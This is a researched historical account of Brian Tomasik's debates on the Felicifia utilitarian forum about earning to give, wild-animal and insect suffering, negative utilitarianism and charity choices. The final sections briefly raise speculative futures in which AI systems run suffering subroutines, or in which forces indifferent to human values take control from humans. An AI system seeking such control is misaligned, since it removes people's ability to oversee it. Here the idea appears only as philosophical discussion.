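# Brian Tomasik's contributions to the Felicifia utilitarian forum

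## The Felicifia forum and Tomasik's part in it, 2006–2014

Felicifia was an online forum for utilitarians, people who judge an act by its effects on the happiness and suffering of everyone involved. It was active from late 2006 to the mid-2010s. Its members discussed several ideas that later became central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, these ideas included the welfare of wild animals, the best time to donate, and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to give the money away. Brian Tomasik, an American researcher born in 1987, was one of Felicifia's most active members. He writes mainly about how to reduce suffering, and he debated the subject on Felicifia with people who shared most of his premises.

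### Two sites with one name

The name Felicifia refers to the felicific calculus, Jeremy Bentham's scheme for adding up pleasures and pains. Seth Baum first used it for a personal blog. The *Timeline of Felicifia* dates the blog's first post to 3 September 2006. Within months, Baum replaced the blog with a community site, Felicifia.com, where members could also post. The site ran on SoapBlox, a platform for group blogs.

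By August 2008 activity had died down, and Baum asked the members what to do with the site. The next month a member called Jinksy, whom the timeline identifies as Sasha Cooper, compared software for a replacement. Cooper and Ryan Carey, a medical student in Melbourne, then launched a new forum at Felicifia.org. The timeline dates the launch to October 2008 with a question mark, and the membership records support that date, since Carey's account dates from 5 October.

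Carey added a wiki in April 2011. Members began leaving for social media at about that time, according to *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022) by Jacy Reese Anthis, who had joined Felicifia as a teenager. Anthis recalls that a Facebook group founded in November 2012 eventually became the main meeting place. Felicifia still drew newcomers in those years. Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, visited regularly in the early 2010s and credits the forum with introducing him to effective altruism, according to the EA Forum. In October 2014 Peter Hurford announced that Felicifia would accept no new users.

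Both sites later went offline, and both survive as copies. Spammers had overrun the first one by the time it closed in 2010. A restored version appeared in 2012 but soon broke down. In *History of Old Felicifia*, Tomasik (2018) describes these failures and the simplified archive that replaced the restored site in 2018. Some of the old links don't work because nobody had saved the whole site.

Tomasik had worried about the second forum while it was still running. In February 2012, in *Felicifia backups*, Tomasik (2012) reported that the Internet Archive had captured the forum only six times in 2011 and not at all since 26 July. James Evans, who maintained the site, replied that weekly backups existed but recommended making extra ones by hand. Carey promised to make them and, after Tomasik reminded him in April, copied both the forum and the wiki. The forum became inaccessible in 2018, and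 Louis Francini has maintained a public archive of it since 2020. Anthis points out that much of what forum members wrote to each other by email and on social media is lost.

### Alan Dawrst

Tomasik studied computer science, mathematics and statistics at Swarthmore College and worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013. His website, first called Utilitarian Essays and later Essays on Reducing Suffering, now has more than 130 articles, including an influential essay on the suffering of wild animals. These details come from his short biography on the EA Forum.

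In his early years online, Tomasik wrote as Alan Dawrst. The blog The Hoover Hog published a long interview with him under that name at the end of October 2008, describing it as a pen-name and noting that he sometimes went by "Utilitarian". He had opened his account on the new forum on 28 October, so the interview shows how he was thinking when he joined. He explained his ethics by adapting the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond, imagining fifteen children instead of one. He said he would think that in their place he would not want to drown, and would look for a way to help without stopping to ask whether a moral law commanded a rescue.

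He also accepted whatever conclusions followed from expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In 2008 this reasoning had led him to Christianity, though he had been an atheist since about the age of six. He reasoned, in a version of Pascal's wager, that any nonzero chance of eternal punishment outweighs every finite loss. He called this "an intellectualized fear of hell" and said that better evidence could change his mind. He told the Hoover Hog that his beliefs in general were "highly volatile", since a good argument obliged him to change them.

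Tomasik's contributions to the first Felicifia are hard to trace. No post from 2006–2008 can be confidently attributed to him here, and a search of the old site would have to cover both "Alan Dawrst" and "Utilitarian".

The second forum's software printed an account's current name beside all its posts, including old ones, so the archive shows "Brian Tomasik" on messages he wrote as Alan Dawrst. Replies from the time still call him Alan. As a result, members appear to discuss an essay by Alan Dawrst before Brian Tomasik explains why he wrote it. The archive also shows an account's final post count beside all its messages, even those written months apart. The totals are 1,130 for Tomasik, 1,065 for Arepo and 682 for Carey.

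### The people he argued with

Arepo was probably Tomasik's most persistent critic on practical questions, and he is almost certainly Sasha Cooper, the forum's co-founder. The evidence is indirect. In *The things that link us* (November 2008), Arepo listed what the first members had in common, beginning with his own fondness for the card game bridge. A newcomer replied that jinksy had invited her, and asked "sasha" whether calling her a bridge addict was an understatement. Arepo answered her message point by point. In *Introductions, I guess* (November 2008), he greeted another acquaintance and said he was currently calling himself "Arepo".

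Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, gave Tomasik both ideas and objections. Pablo Stafforini, a philosopher in Oxford, ran a website about utilitarian philosophers. When it came back online in 2013, Stafforini (2013) gave part of the credit to Tomasik, "who kept nagging me", in *utilitarian.net and utilitarianism.net*. Carey mainly wanted to win more people over to utilitarianism. Hurford, who now uses the surname Wildeford, was a college student. Jesper Östman posted under his own name, while Hedonic Treader used a pseudonym that plays on the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad luck.

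### Earning to give

In January 2010 Anthis, a high-school student who said he had no particular strengths, posted as WeAreNow to ask the forum which careers a utilitarian should consider. The first reply in the thread, *Utilitarian careers?*, came from Arepo, who recommended "quite a persuasive essay" by Alan Dawrst. Dawrst concluded that utilitarians should earn as much as they can and donate as much of it as they can bear to the most effective causes.

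Tomasik had been working on the idea since high school, where his club sold pizza to raise money against hunger. Each sale took members a combined five to seven hours and brought in about $150. A friend's father earned perhaps $100 an hour, and Tomasik wondered why the club did not simply ask him for an hour and a half of his pay. He tells the story in an appendix to *Why activists should consider making lots of money*, a 2006 essay he has since revised.

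The argument begins with Alice, who is chosen over ten other applicants to coordinate a charity's campaigns. Had she not applied, one of the others would have done the job, perhaps a little less well, so her contribution is only the difference between her work and that person's. If Alice instead takes a corporate job and gives away much of her salary, she replaces someone who would probably have given away little, so most of her gift is a net gain. If she can donate $90,000 a year and charity workers earn $30,000, she can apparently pay for three of them, whereas working for the charity herself would have added only a fraction of one.

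Tomasik warns that this sum is too generous, because good charity workers would often have done good elsewhere. In his example, Organization X pays Bob $40,000, and Bob produces 1.3 units of value. Without that money, he would have worked for Organization Y and produced 1.0. Organization Y instead hires Chris, who produces 0.6 and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. The $40,000 therefore buys 1.3 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.9 units, rather than the 1.3 that Bob produces.

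The essay also makes larger concessions. Pay may differ 3- to 15-fold between the two sectors, but the cost-effectiveness of donations may differ 20- to 100-fold. Someone who learns where money does the most good, through research or by working in a charity, may therefore achieve more than someone who earns it. A new or unpopular cause may also have nobody to hire. Tomasik followed this reasoning in his own career when he left Microsoft after four years to do research full-time, partly because he had too many topics to study before he could tell where to donate.

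On the forum, Arepo accepted the principle but doubted that finance was the best career for most people. He argued that one has to multiply the value of a career by the chance of staying interested in it, and that people who enjoy their work probably give away more of their pay. He added that telling recruits to become bankers would make utilitarianism even harder to promote. Stafforini replied that salaries vary more between careers than motivation does, though he admitted he had no data. Carey thought persuasion was more promising, reasoning that someone who converts two others to utilitarianism does twice as much good as one person helping directly.

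Tomasik agreed with much of this in his reply, the twelfth post in the thread. He pointed out that money could pay other people to do the persuading, and that it is easier to leave a lucrative career than to enter one late. Against the advice to do whatever one is good at, he gave the example of a meatpacker who works one and a half times as fast as anyone else but would still earn more as a very bad investment banker. He then conceded Arepo's main point from his own experience. He could not force himself into a stressful finance job and had settled for software, and he left open whether that was "optimal or just selfish". The disagreement depended largely on how many people stay in careers they dislike, and neither side had figures on that.

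In this thread, Arepo brought up earning to give, and Stafforini already knew the essay. Both credited Dawrst, so the members plainly took the argument from him, but this does not show who first posted about it on either site, or that Tomasik introduced it to Felicifia.

Tomasik was also not the first to have the idea. The philosopher Peter Unger had stated it explicitly in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), which tells academic lawyers and economists that many of them act seriously wrongly unless they move to far better-paid jobs and give most of the proceeds away. The EA Forum calls Tomasik's essay the first explicit statement of the argument, relying on Jeff Kaufman's blog post *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012). Kaufman had found nothing older when he first published the post, but a reader sent him Unger's passage within two weeks. Stafforini had mentioned Unger's discussion in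 the careers thread more than two years earlier. Kaufman's sequel, *History of Earning to Give II* (2013), adds a letter that a recent graduate sent to Peter Singer around 1998. Tomasik says that he worked out the argument independently, with some help from a 2004 article by the animal activist Jack Norris, and that at least three friends had reached it separately.

The name "earning to give", at least, came from Tomasik. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had been calling the practice "professional philanthropy". Kaufman found this misleading, and Tomasik suggested the new name when Kaufman asked for alternatives in August 2012.

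### Weighing happiness against suffering

Members disagreed about the goal of utilitarianism as well as about careers, which were a means to it. In *Utilitarianism/consequentialism*, Carey described each school briefly for newcomers, saying that classical utilitarians want to improve wellbeing and negative utilitarians want to reduce suffering. By June 2012 the dispute between the two had taken over an unrelated thread, so Hutch (2012) opened a new one for it, *The correct type of utilitarianism*, and took the classical side.

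Classical utilitarianism is the view that the best act is the one that yields the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, with equal amounts of each counting equally. Anyone who applies it needs an exchange rate, a view on how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering. For example, a choice might give 1,000 people one very good day each but cause another person a day of torture. If a classical utilitarian judges that 100 of those good days make up for the torture, as some might, the balance is 1,000 − 100 = 900 good days, and the choice is right.

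Tomasik used the name negative-leaning utilitarianism (NLU) for a utilitarianism with a very high but finite exchange rate between extreme suffering and happiness. If one day of torture counts as much as a million good days, an act that causes a day of torture and gives 1,000 people a good day each has a balance of 1,000 − 1,000,000 = −999,000, so it is wrong. The act would be right if it gave two million people a good day each.

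Negative utilitarianism (NU) is a family of views that put reducing suffering first. In the version Tomasik discussed in 2013, no amount of happiness can outweigh hellish suffering. Philosophers say that such suffering has lexical priority over happiness. The term comes from dictionary order, in which every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

The figure of 100 in the example is only a judgement, because nobody can measure the two in a common unit. Two people can agree to give equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight and still differ ten-thousandfold over how much suffering a day of torture contains.

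## Wild animals and insects: the threads of 2010–2013

In July 2009, while still writing as Alan Dawrst, Tomasik set out his case for caring about wild animals in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, an essay now on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk. He argues that nature contains far more suffering than farms and laboratories do, and that animal advocates should try to make people care about it. Felicifia's members debated his premises and practical advice for several years.

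### The essay's argument

The argument starts from population estimates. An undated Spanish translation, *La importancia del sufrimiento de los animales salvajes*, preserves an early version, whose table of rough world populations lists 24 billion livestock, between 100 billion and a trillion amphibians, and at least a billion billion (10¹⁸) insects, or about 40 million insects for every farm animal.

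Most wild animals are also small and short-lived. An adult horn fly, for example, lives two to four weeks. Many of these species are r-selected, meaning that parents produce large numbers of offspring, few of which survive. A starling lays four to six eggs, a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000 and a scallop about two million. In a stable population, an average of one offspring per parent survives to replace it, and the rest die early.

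Suppose a pair of bullfrogs breeds once and produces 10,000 eggs. Two of the young replace their parents, and 9,998 die before they can breed. If only a tenth of those, about 1,000, live long enough to feel anything, their suffering outweighs the survivors' happiness unless each survivor's life contains more than 500 times as much net happiness as each early death contains suffering. If only one in a hundred lives that long, the figure falls to 50, and if none do, the early deaths involve no suffering. Only the range for the number of eggs comes from the essay, and nobody knows the other figures.

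Tomasik judges the balance of happiness and suffering in the wild partly by introspection. He would give up several years of his own life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild, and a minnow or an insect often has only weeks or months of life to offset such a death. He admits that people who imagine themselves in an animal's place can overestimate its suffering, since many animals have better coats than ours and constant stress would waste their energy. He also warns of the opposite mistake, that readers who are warm, fed and safe may assume other creatures feel much the same.

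Peter Singer had argued that stopping lions from eating gazelles would probably do more harm than good. Tomasik agrees that ecology is too complicated for quick fixes, but replies that people already change habitats on a huge scale and could at least study what this does to the animals. A later pamphlet (2014) from his website Reducing Suffering also rejects policing nature and puts research first. In the essay, his priority is to spread concern for wild animals, partly so that future generations don't carry wild-animal suffering to other planets.

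### A lobby group for wild animals

In *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?*, spindoctor (2010) wrote that a couple of pages by Alan Dawrst had been enough to show that wild animal suffering was one of the key ethical questions. Spindoctor guessed that fewer than a hundred people were spreading the idea and wanted there to be a thousand. People's reactions to individual animals gave some reason for hope. A BBC cameraman had felt guilty about spending days filming Komodo dragons as they waited for a wounded cow to weaken, and a koala became world-famous after a firefighter gave it water during the 2009 Australian bushfires.

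Arepo thought all utilitarians would accept the principle, but he saw several obstacles. Large interventions in nature have unpredictable effects. Without predators, for instance, prey populations may boom and then starve. Few animal lovers care much about spiders, and many find predators appealing. The right policy also depends on whether wild animals are happy on balance. Arepo suspected they weren't. In that case, the most realistic solution might one day be to wipe out most non-human life, a conclusion he found "very emotionally unpalatable". If they were happy, a utilitarian might want more of them.

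Gee Joe, a vegan from Spain, wanted to put farmed animals first because people can already help them by changing what they eat, whereas nobody yet has the means to do much for wild ones. Gee Joe also feared that a campaign for wildlife could attract ridicule and backfire, just as critics use Singer's least popular opinions as an excuse to dismiss his views on poverty and factory farming.

Spindoctor answered that nothing guarantees future people will care about wild animals. Even if the animal movement succeeds, they might feel responsible only for animals under human control and leave nature "pristine and apart". Spindoctor therefore thought someone had to start spreading the idea now, perhaps with just a website. Arepo thought there was little danger of this, because concern for wild animals follows from utilitarianism and should last as long as utilitarianism does. Spindoctor, who was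 fairly new to the subject, deferred to him.

Tomasik joined the thread seven weeks later and took spindoctor's original side. He wrote that forum members easily forget how varied human values are, and that most people who consider the question, including many vegetarians, think nature should be left alone. He expected vegetarian campaigns to help wild animals on balance but worried that they would also create more defenders of wilderness. Jesper Östman had noticed something similar. The utilitarians he knew who thought eating meat could be justified immediately accepted the importance of wild animals, while some of the vegans resisted it.

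Over the next few months Tomasik collected comments from animal-rights forums, including one from a vegan who wrote "I want nature to win". He later reused many of them in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. Because he picked the comments himself, they show that the attitude exists but not how common it is. He asks for a proper survey in the essay.

### Whether insects feel pain

Insects make up a large share of the animals in Tomasik's estimates, so whether they feel anything matters a great deal. In *Do insects feel pain?*, biznor (2010) asked how to kill crickets humanely, because he or she planned to eat them instead of meat. Biznor had found a web page claiming that insects feel no pain because they have no nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to injury.

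Tomasik disputed this by citing a review by Jane Smith, which describes such cells in leeches. Smith also reports that insects have opioid-like substances, and that opiate drugs change how honeybees and praying mantises respond to harmful stimuli. The leech evidence doesn't refute the web page, since leeches aren't insects. The drug studies are more relevant, but the responses they describe could still be unconscious reflexes.

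Tomasik did not claim that insects suffer, but he gave weight to the chance that they do. He preferred this expected-value approach to assuming that insects suffer until someone proves otherwise, as some scientists recommend. If a cricket had a 1% chance of feeling as much pain as a chicken, for example, hurting 100 crickets would count as much as hurting one chicken. But he told biznor not to worry much about eating crickets, since the pesticides used on other food might kill far more insects. He was more concerned about the cost, because the money could go to Vegan Outreach, a charity that promotes veganism.

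Arepo had already criticised this reasoning in the lobby thread. He argued that even if insects feel something, they might feel so little that all the world's insects together have less emotion than one vole. He thought higher intensities were less likely, and called insect suffering worth considering but "not worth treating as a black hole for resources".

The intensity of insects' experience matters as much as the probability that they are conscious. If each insect has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious and, if conscious, feels a thousandth as much as a farm animal, then 10¹⁸ insects count as much as 10¹² farm animals, about 40 times the number alive. At the same probability, if they feel only a billionth as much, they count as much as a million farm animals. Tomasik acknowledges in the essay that his argument would be weaker if intensity depended on the amount of neural tissue.

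Later writers have returned to Arepo's point. According to *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, someone could be certain that shrimp feel pain and still think they feel too little to deserve priority. Researchers have since tried to estimate the intensity, but the answers depend heavily on the method. *Might intense agony be widespread* cites a 2024 estimate by Bob Fischer and colleagues that shrimp suffer 8% as intensely as humans. It also gives Fischer's figures for how good or bad a shrimp's life can be, adjusted for the chance that it feels anything. The figure is 40% of the human value in one model and 0.035% in another, a difference of more than a thousandfold.

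The members also disagreed about what counts as evidence of pain. In *pesticides and the possibility of insect suffering*, Ruairi (2011) argued that an animal that learns to avoid harm must feel pain, and DanielLC agreed. Ruairi asked the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who guessed that pain requires a cortex and pointed out that even computer programs can learn. Tomasik agreed that learning doesn't prove pain. He cited blindsight, in which people respond to objects without consciously seeing them. An insect might likewise react intelligently to an injury without suffering.

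Tomasik thought an animal deserved moral concern if it was consciously aware of its own emotional states as good or bad. DanielLC objected that people aren't always reflecting on their consciousness. Tomasik replied that they are still aware of their emotions, unlike a patient under general anaesthesia.

He remained unsure whether insects suffer. Some keep eating while another animal eats them, which he called one of the best arguments he had heard against insect suffering. But insects might be sensitive to other kinds of harm, just as humans feel many injuries but feel nothing when radiation damages them. He quoted a report of an ant that recoiled and tried to wipe itself after a researcher spilled acetone on it.

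Benjamin raised a different complaint in biznor's thread in March 2013. He argued that if insects can suffer, they can probably enjoy things too, yet Tomasik's essays mostly gave examples of suffering and did not weigh them systematically against the good. Ruairi replied that, with so many early deaths, suffering probably outweighs enjoyment. Benjamin thought this might be right, but noted that Tomasik himself had left open how many of the young suffer, and how much.

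### Shulman's challenge to vegan advocates

In July 2013 Carl Shulman argued that if wild animals' lives are mostly bad, vegan campaigns may increase suffering. Arepo (2013) brought the argument to the forum in *Shulman's Vegan advocacy & pessimism re wild animal welfare*.

Producing meat takes extra farmland, because farmers have to grow feed for the animals. Cultivated land produces about 650 grams of carbon in plant matter per square metre each year, compared with 1,250 in temperate forest and 2,000 in tropical rainforest. People and livestock also eat much of what cultivated land produces. This leaves less food for wild animals, so meat production probably reduces their numbers. If their lives are bad and they vastly outnumber farmed animals, persuading people to give up meat would cause more suffering than it prevents, at least in the short run.

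Shulman was agnostic about whether wild animals' lives are bad. He was addressing advocates who believed they are and still called vegan outreach the most cost-effective way to help animals. These advocates could answer that new vegans might eventually care about wild animals, but Shulman pointed out that they could then no longer claim that outreach had a proven record of reducing suffering.

Daniel Dorado, a member from Madrid, agreed with much of this. He recommended campaigning against speciesism (discrimination against animals because of their species) instead of promoting veganism alone, because he thought this would make people more willing to care about wild animals. Hurford wrote that Shulman had lowered his opinion of promoting veganism "at least a little bit". He still found it plausible that vegan campaigns were the most efficient way to spread antispeciesism, but he wasn't confident.

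Tomasik told Shulman he had held the same concerns since 2006. He thought meat production was only slightly more likely than not to reduce wild populations. Meat production contributes to climate change, which he thought had about a 50% chance of helping wild animals. New farmland in the United States also probably replaces grassland, which produces about as much plant matter as crops do. He supported vegan outreach mainly for its effect on attitudes and did not think animal years spared per dollar was the right measure.

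This answer defends vegan outreach against Shulman's argument only by conceding his point about the evidence. The case for outreach then depends on what new vegans come to believe about nature, and Tomasik had worried since 2010 that they would defend nature.

### Does suffering outweigh happiness in nature?

In the lobby thread, Tomasik had recommended a 1995 paper by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who tried to prove mathematically that suffering predominates in nature. Ng reasoned that feelings use energy, so natural selection should limit them. In his model, animals suffer if they fail to survive and breed, they enjoy themselves if they succeed, and far more fail than succeed.

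In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng showed that the proof contained an error. With the error fixed, Groff explains in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, the balance could go either way, because natural selection may make each failure less unpleasant when failure is more common. Suppose 1,000 animals fail for each one that succeeds. Suffering outweighs enjoyment two to one if a failure feels 1/500 as bad as a success feels good, but enjoyment outweighs suffering two to one if a failure feels only 1/2,000 as bad.

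Tomasik congratulated Groff and said that the proof had never influenced him much. Friends had told him in 2006 that it was too speculative, and he agreed. The early version of his essay nevertheless cites Ng's result without that warning. The correction doesn't affect his main reason, that most offspring die soon after birth, but it shows that counting the deaths is not enough.

The philosopher Michael Plant makes a broader criticism in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*. He calls Tomasik the main current proponent of the view that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, and rejects the case for it as unprovable. He also points out that Tomasik takes the view as far as the idea of destroying ecosystems so that fewer animals exist.

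Tomasik has since accepted that any comparison of pain with pleasure involves value judgements. He says his claim that no amount of pleasure outweighs unbearable suffering mainly reflects his own negative-utilitarian values. Someone who gives suffering less weight relative to pleasure could therefore agree with him about how wild animals live and die and still think their happiness outweighs their suffering. In the journal version of the essay, Tomasik (2015) says only that suffering "plausibly dominates".

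### Revisions to the essay and a new charity

The current text of the wild-animal essay at the Center on Long-Term Risk, last edited in May 2020, contains several points that the Spanish translation lacks. One came directly from Felicifia. In March 2013 Hedonic Treader suggested that short-lived animals might feel less pain, because they have less time to use what they learn from it. Tomasik was sceptical, but in July he wrote a separate essay inspired partly by this comment. He concluded that evolution may make short-lived animals more reckless, but that this could be because they feel less fear or because they get more pleasure from success. In the wild-animal essay, he now concedes that short-lived animals might suffer less from a given injury.

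Other additions match the threads, though Tomasik doesn't credit them. He now warns that the animal movement may increase support for wilderness, as he had in April 2010. He also explains that making insecticides more humane is different from using less insecticide, a distinction he had drawn for Ruairi in December 2011. If insects' lives are bad, insecticides may prevent more suffering than they cause. A new section on when young animals become sentient is relevant to Benjamin's question, but Tomasik concludes only that a significant fraction of them may be conscious when they die.

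Tomasik's advice on publicity became more cautious. In the Spanish version, he wanted to reach the general public and accepted the risk of putting people off because he thought wild animals mattered so much. He later recommended starting with receptive groups such as philosophers, scientists and animal activists. This is closer to Gee Joe's position, although Tomasik doesn't say what changed his mind.

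The early version also supports the idea of an organisation for wild animals. In April 2010 Tomasik had invited spindoctor to help build one, and on 22 December 2012 he told friends by email that "our wild-animal organization has finally arrived". This was Animal Ethics, which he named in full in his discussion with Shulman and called the world's first charity focused on wild-animal suffering. He removed some details from the emails he copied to the lobby thread, but the initials appear in an exchange from October 2012, where his reply repeats a friend's "I think we should" as "I think AE should".

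Hurford doubted that the cause would catch on, because it gives supporters nothing as concrete to do as changing their diet. Tomasik replied that the civil-rights movement had succeeded partly by changing what people thought, and that supporters could always pay for research. When Hedonic Treader asked how much money such a charity could use, Tomasik suggested $25,000 a year for one employee and $125,000 for four to six. He guessed that even with 500 people and $15 million a year, the charity would still compete with Vegan Outreach. These numbers were rough guesses, and he gave no data for them.

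Dorado announced the website of the charity, Animal Ethics, in April 2014, and Tomasik replied, "Yes, it finally happened." The charity's scope was broader than spindoctor had proposed. It would provide information on animal ethics in general and resources for advocates, with wild animals as one of its subjects.

Hedonic Treader liked the website but thought the charity relied too much on persuasion. The user argued that better meat substitutes, for example, would probably do more than advertisements for vegetarianism because they make the moral choice easier, and that research into what determines the amount of wild-animal suffering might help in the same way. Tomasik answered that research mainly helps in the short term, whereas a movement can respond to new situations and persuade governments to pay for larger projects. He said he might favour a technology for wild animals if it was as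 likely to change people's minds as laboratory-grown meat, but he didn't know of one.

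## From funding AI research to preventing future suffering, 2009–2013

Tomasik wanted to fund a charity that would reduce suffering on the largest possible scale, and in 2009 he chose an institute that aimed to make advanced AI safe. By 2013 he thought that humanity's spread into space would probably cause more suffering than it prevented, and he had turned to improving the values of whoever would control the future.

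### The case for SIAI

In early July, Tomasik (2009) told the forum in *Charities* that he planned to donate at least $15,000 a year and asked what different organisations could do with the money. He most wanted to promote concern for wild animals but knew of no charity that did so, and he listed three alternatives.

One was Vegan Outreach, which he estimated prevented between 2 and 358 slaughters per dollar. Another was a campaign to extend the American law on humane slaughter to chickens, which would affect about 200 billion birds over 20 years. If the law made slaughter a quarter less painful, that would be equivalent to preventing 50 billion slaughters. If $10 million raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points, each dollar would prevent the equivalent of 2,500 slaughters (50 billion × 0.5 ÷ 10 million). But most of a farmed chicken's suffering comes before slaughter, and Tomasik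 expected the campaign to change fewer minds than Vegan Outreach's leaflets.

The last option was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It worked on "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities and still act on human values. On 19 July Tomasik wrote that he was leaning towards SIAI and opened a separate thread to discuss it.

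He argued there that humans might one day affect far more sentient beings across space than will ever live on Earth. He thought the chance was small, but the number of beings was so large that it dominated the expected-value calculation. He thought research was valuable because one discovery could overturn a utilitarian's priorities, as had happened to him several years earlier when he realised that animals can feel pain. He had also arranged for SIAI to do a project of special interest to people who want to prevent suffering on a huge scale. This was probably a paper on "acausal trade", which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. An SIAI staff member later listed that paper as funded by "Utilitarian", one of Tomasik's online names.

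Tomasik himself raised the main objection, which was that few people shared his concern for animals, so an AI that was friendly by ordinary human standards might fill the universe with wildlife. He asked at what point it would be better to spread his own values than to fund AI research. For now, he still considered SIAI's general fund "probably" an excellent choice, partly because several SIAI members leaned towards utilitarianism.

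Arepo attacked the estimate behind the donation. Tomasik had said he would prefer a charity with a 20% chance of producing 60 units of good to one certain to produce 10, since 0.2 × 60 = 12. Arepo accepted the principle but thought that real long shots have many hidden ways to fail. He halved SIAI's value because AI might arrive much later than expected, divided it by eight because rich donors might pay for the work anyway, and divided it by a hundred because AI might turn out to be a poorer use of resources than other problems. He gave no total, but his sixteen secular discounts multiply to about one in 29 million. (A seventeenth allowed for God replacing humanity, in case Tomasik still acted on his wager about Christianity.)

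Tomasik praised the list and replied that even a discount of 10⁻¹⁵, about 35 million times harsher, would leave work on humanity's future far ahead of Fred Hollows, a charity that treats blindness. Carey, who worried about utilitarianism's reputation, wrote that he would much rather Tomasik promoted SIAI on some other moral basis.

Discounts like these can hardly defeat an argument from astronomical numbers, because they shrink the expected benefit without turning it into a harm. But one of Arepo's discounts, a quarter, was for the possibility that life contains more suffering than happiness, in which case an AI that wiped it out would do good. If the future is bad on balance, preventing extinction does harm, and the astronomical numbers become an argument against SIAI.

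### The 2011 debate on existential risk

Tomasik had committed to SIAI for only one year, and he was donating to animal charities by the time the forum debated whether humanity's survival was desirable. Hedonic Treader (2011) started that debate in April with *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?* Existential risk includes the risk of human extinction and the risk of permanently and drastically losing the good that Earth-originating life could bring about. The thread was mostly about whether that life would spread through the galaxy.

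Hedonic Treader had read an estimate that space colonization could add 10⁴¹ years of life, and complained that writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom too easily assumed that these years would be worth living. The future population might consist of minds designed never to suffer, or it might include 10³⁰ or more torture victims. Hedonic Treader thought a negative utilitarian should generally welcome a higher existential risk, whereas a classical utilitarian would first need to know what the lives would be like.

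Carey took the classical utilitarian side. He was unsure whether people are happy on balance and make others happy, but he thought they would more likely than not become more ethical. He therefore wanted to reduce existential risk, and suggested preparing the public for the subject by promoting utilitarianism.

DanielLC argued that people with the power to choose would not build a society that made them miserable. They might still give animals bad lives, but the universe has limited energy, and a large population would not waste it on wildlife. A small population might, but there would be too few such people for this to matter much.

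Östman also thought fairly happy colonizers were much more likely than severely tortured ones. He added that even a negative utilitarian might favour colonization if space already contained vast numbers of suffering aliens whom the colonizers could help. Hedonic Treader replied with a paper suggesting that planets with as much life as Earth are very rare, which would leave fewer aliens to rescue.

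When Tomasik joined the discussion, he pointed out that civilizations might devote a fair share of their computing power to suffering. Scientists might simulate conscious beings, or suffering might itself be useful for computation, for example in programs that learn through reward and punishment. This possibility weakens DanielLC's argument, because running a process that does useful work doesn't waste energy. Tomasik also thought colonization could have a benefit, since if aliens were running such programs, humans might use trade to persuade them to stop. Hedonic Treader found this speculative, since civilizations so far apart in space and time would probably not be at similar stages of development.

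The discussion then turned to whether punishment is necessary. Hedonic Treader cited David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering with biotechnology. Pearce believes that differences between more and less pleasant states could guide behaviour as well as pain does. If so, a civilization would have little reason to use pain, except to threaten its enemies. Östman added that contented workaholics produce far more than slaves, so competition should favour happy digital workers. He mainly worried that crude training by reward and punishment might work better even for demanding tasks. Tomasik replied that this was what he had in mind. He also feared a process like natural selection, in which engineers create many minds and keep the few that overcome the obstacles set for them.

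Tomasik chose "to punt on the question" of whether existential risk was good or bad, and to support work that would make future people more likely to reduce suffering if humanity survived. This was why he gave to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, another animal charity. He hoped that concern for farmed animals would eventually extend to wild ones. He also noted that human survival could easily be beneficial if one considered only the next two billion years on Earth, because people destroy the habitats in which wild animals would otherwise suffer.

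In July he wrote in the *Charities* thread that he still gave about $15,000 a year, the most his employer would match, and that the money was then going to Vegan Outreach. He was saving the rest for work that no charity funded, such as paying students to study whether insects suffer.

The uncertainty about the future soon complicated other donation decisions. Hedonic Treader was considering donating to New Harvest, a charity that promotes laboratory-grown meat, but worried that cleaner meat production would make civilization more sustainable and so more likely to spread suffering through space. Tomasik instead recommended Vegan Outreach, which he thought carried a similar risk but would also make people care more about animals. Hedonic Treader doubted that moral arguments would move a majority to give up something they enjoyed. When another member, Mike Radivis, imagined a culture that was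 used to tormenting beings in virtual worlds, Tomasik answered, "That's one of the reasons I'm wary of humanity's survival."

### How the future might contain vast suffering

The effective altruist Robert Wiblin asked for examples of futures with a lot of suffering, and on 13 December 2011 Tomasik described three. He did not claim they were the most likely outcomes.

In the first, humans make other planets habitable and stock them with animals, or send life out across the galaxy. Most of these animals would never evolve into intelligent beings able to improve their own lives, so many more planets would have the kind of suffering he saw in nature.

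The second involves sentient simulations. People with enormous computers might recreate human history, including its death camps, and scientists might simulate trillions of creatures that never existed. Tomasik compared these simulations to a standard machine learning exercise in which a simulated mouse learns to avoid a cat. He feared that later versions of the mouse would be self-aware enough to feel terror.

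Tomasik credited the third, suffering subroutines, to Carl Shulman. These are parts of a large computer system that might suffer while doing useful work. Simple learning programs, for example, might come to resemble the processes that produce pain in a brain, and an AI might run them in huge numbers because they were profitable. Shulman added that humane motives could prevent this in a world without strong competition.

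A year later, in an introduction dated 6 December 2012, Tomasik made competition central to his argument. He wrote that if humanity survived, the most likely outcome was that forces like natural selection would take control away from humans. Work to prevent an asteroid strike, for instance, would then mainly increase the chance that something indifferent to human values took over the galaxy. Tomasik disagreed with people who expected a highly intelligent AI to discover the moral truth and behave well. He doubted that there was such a truth, and added that knowing it would not be enough, since many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

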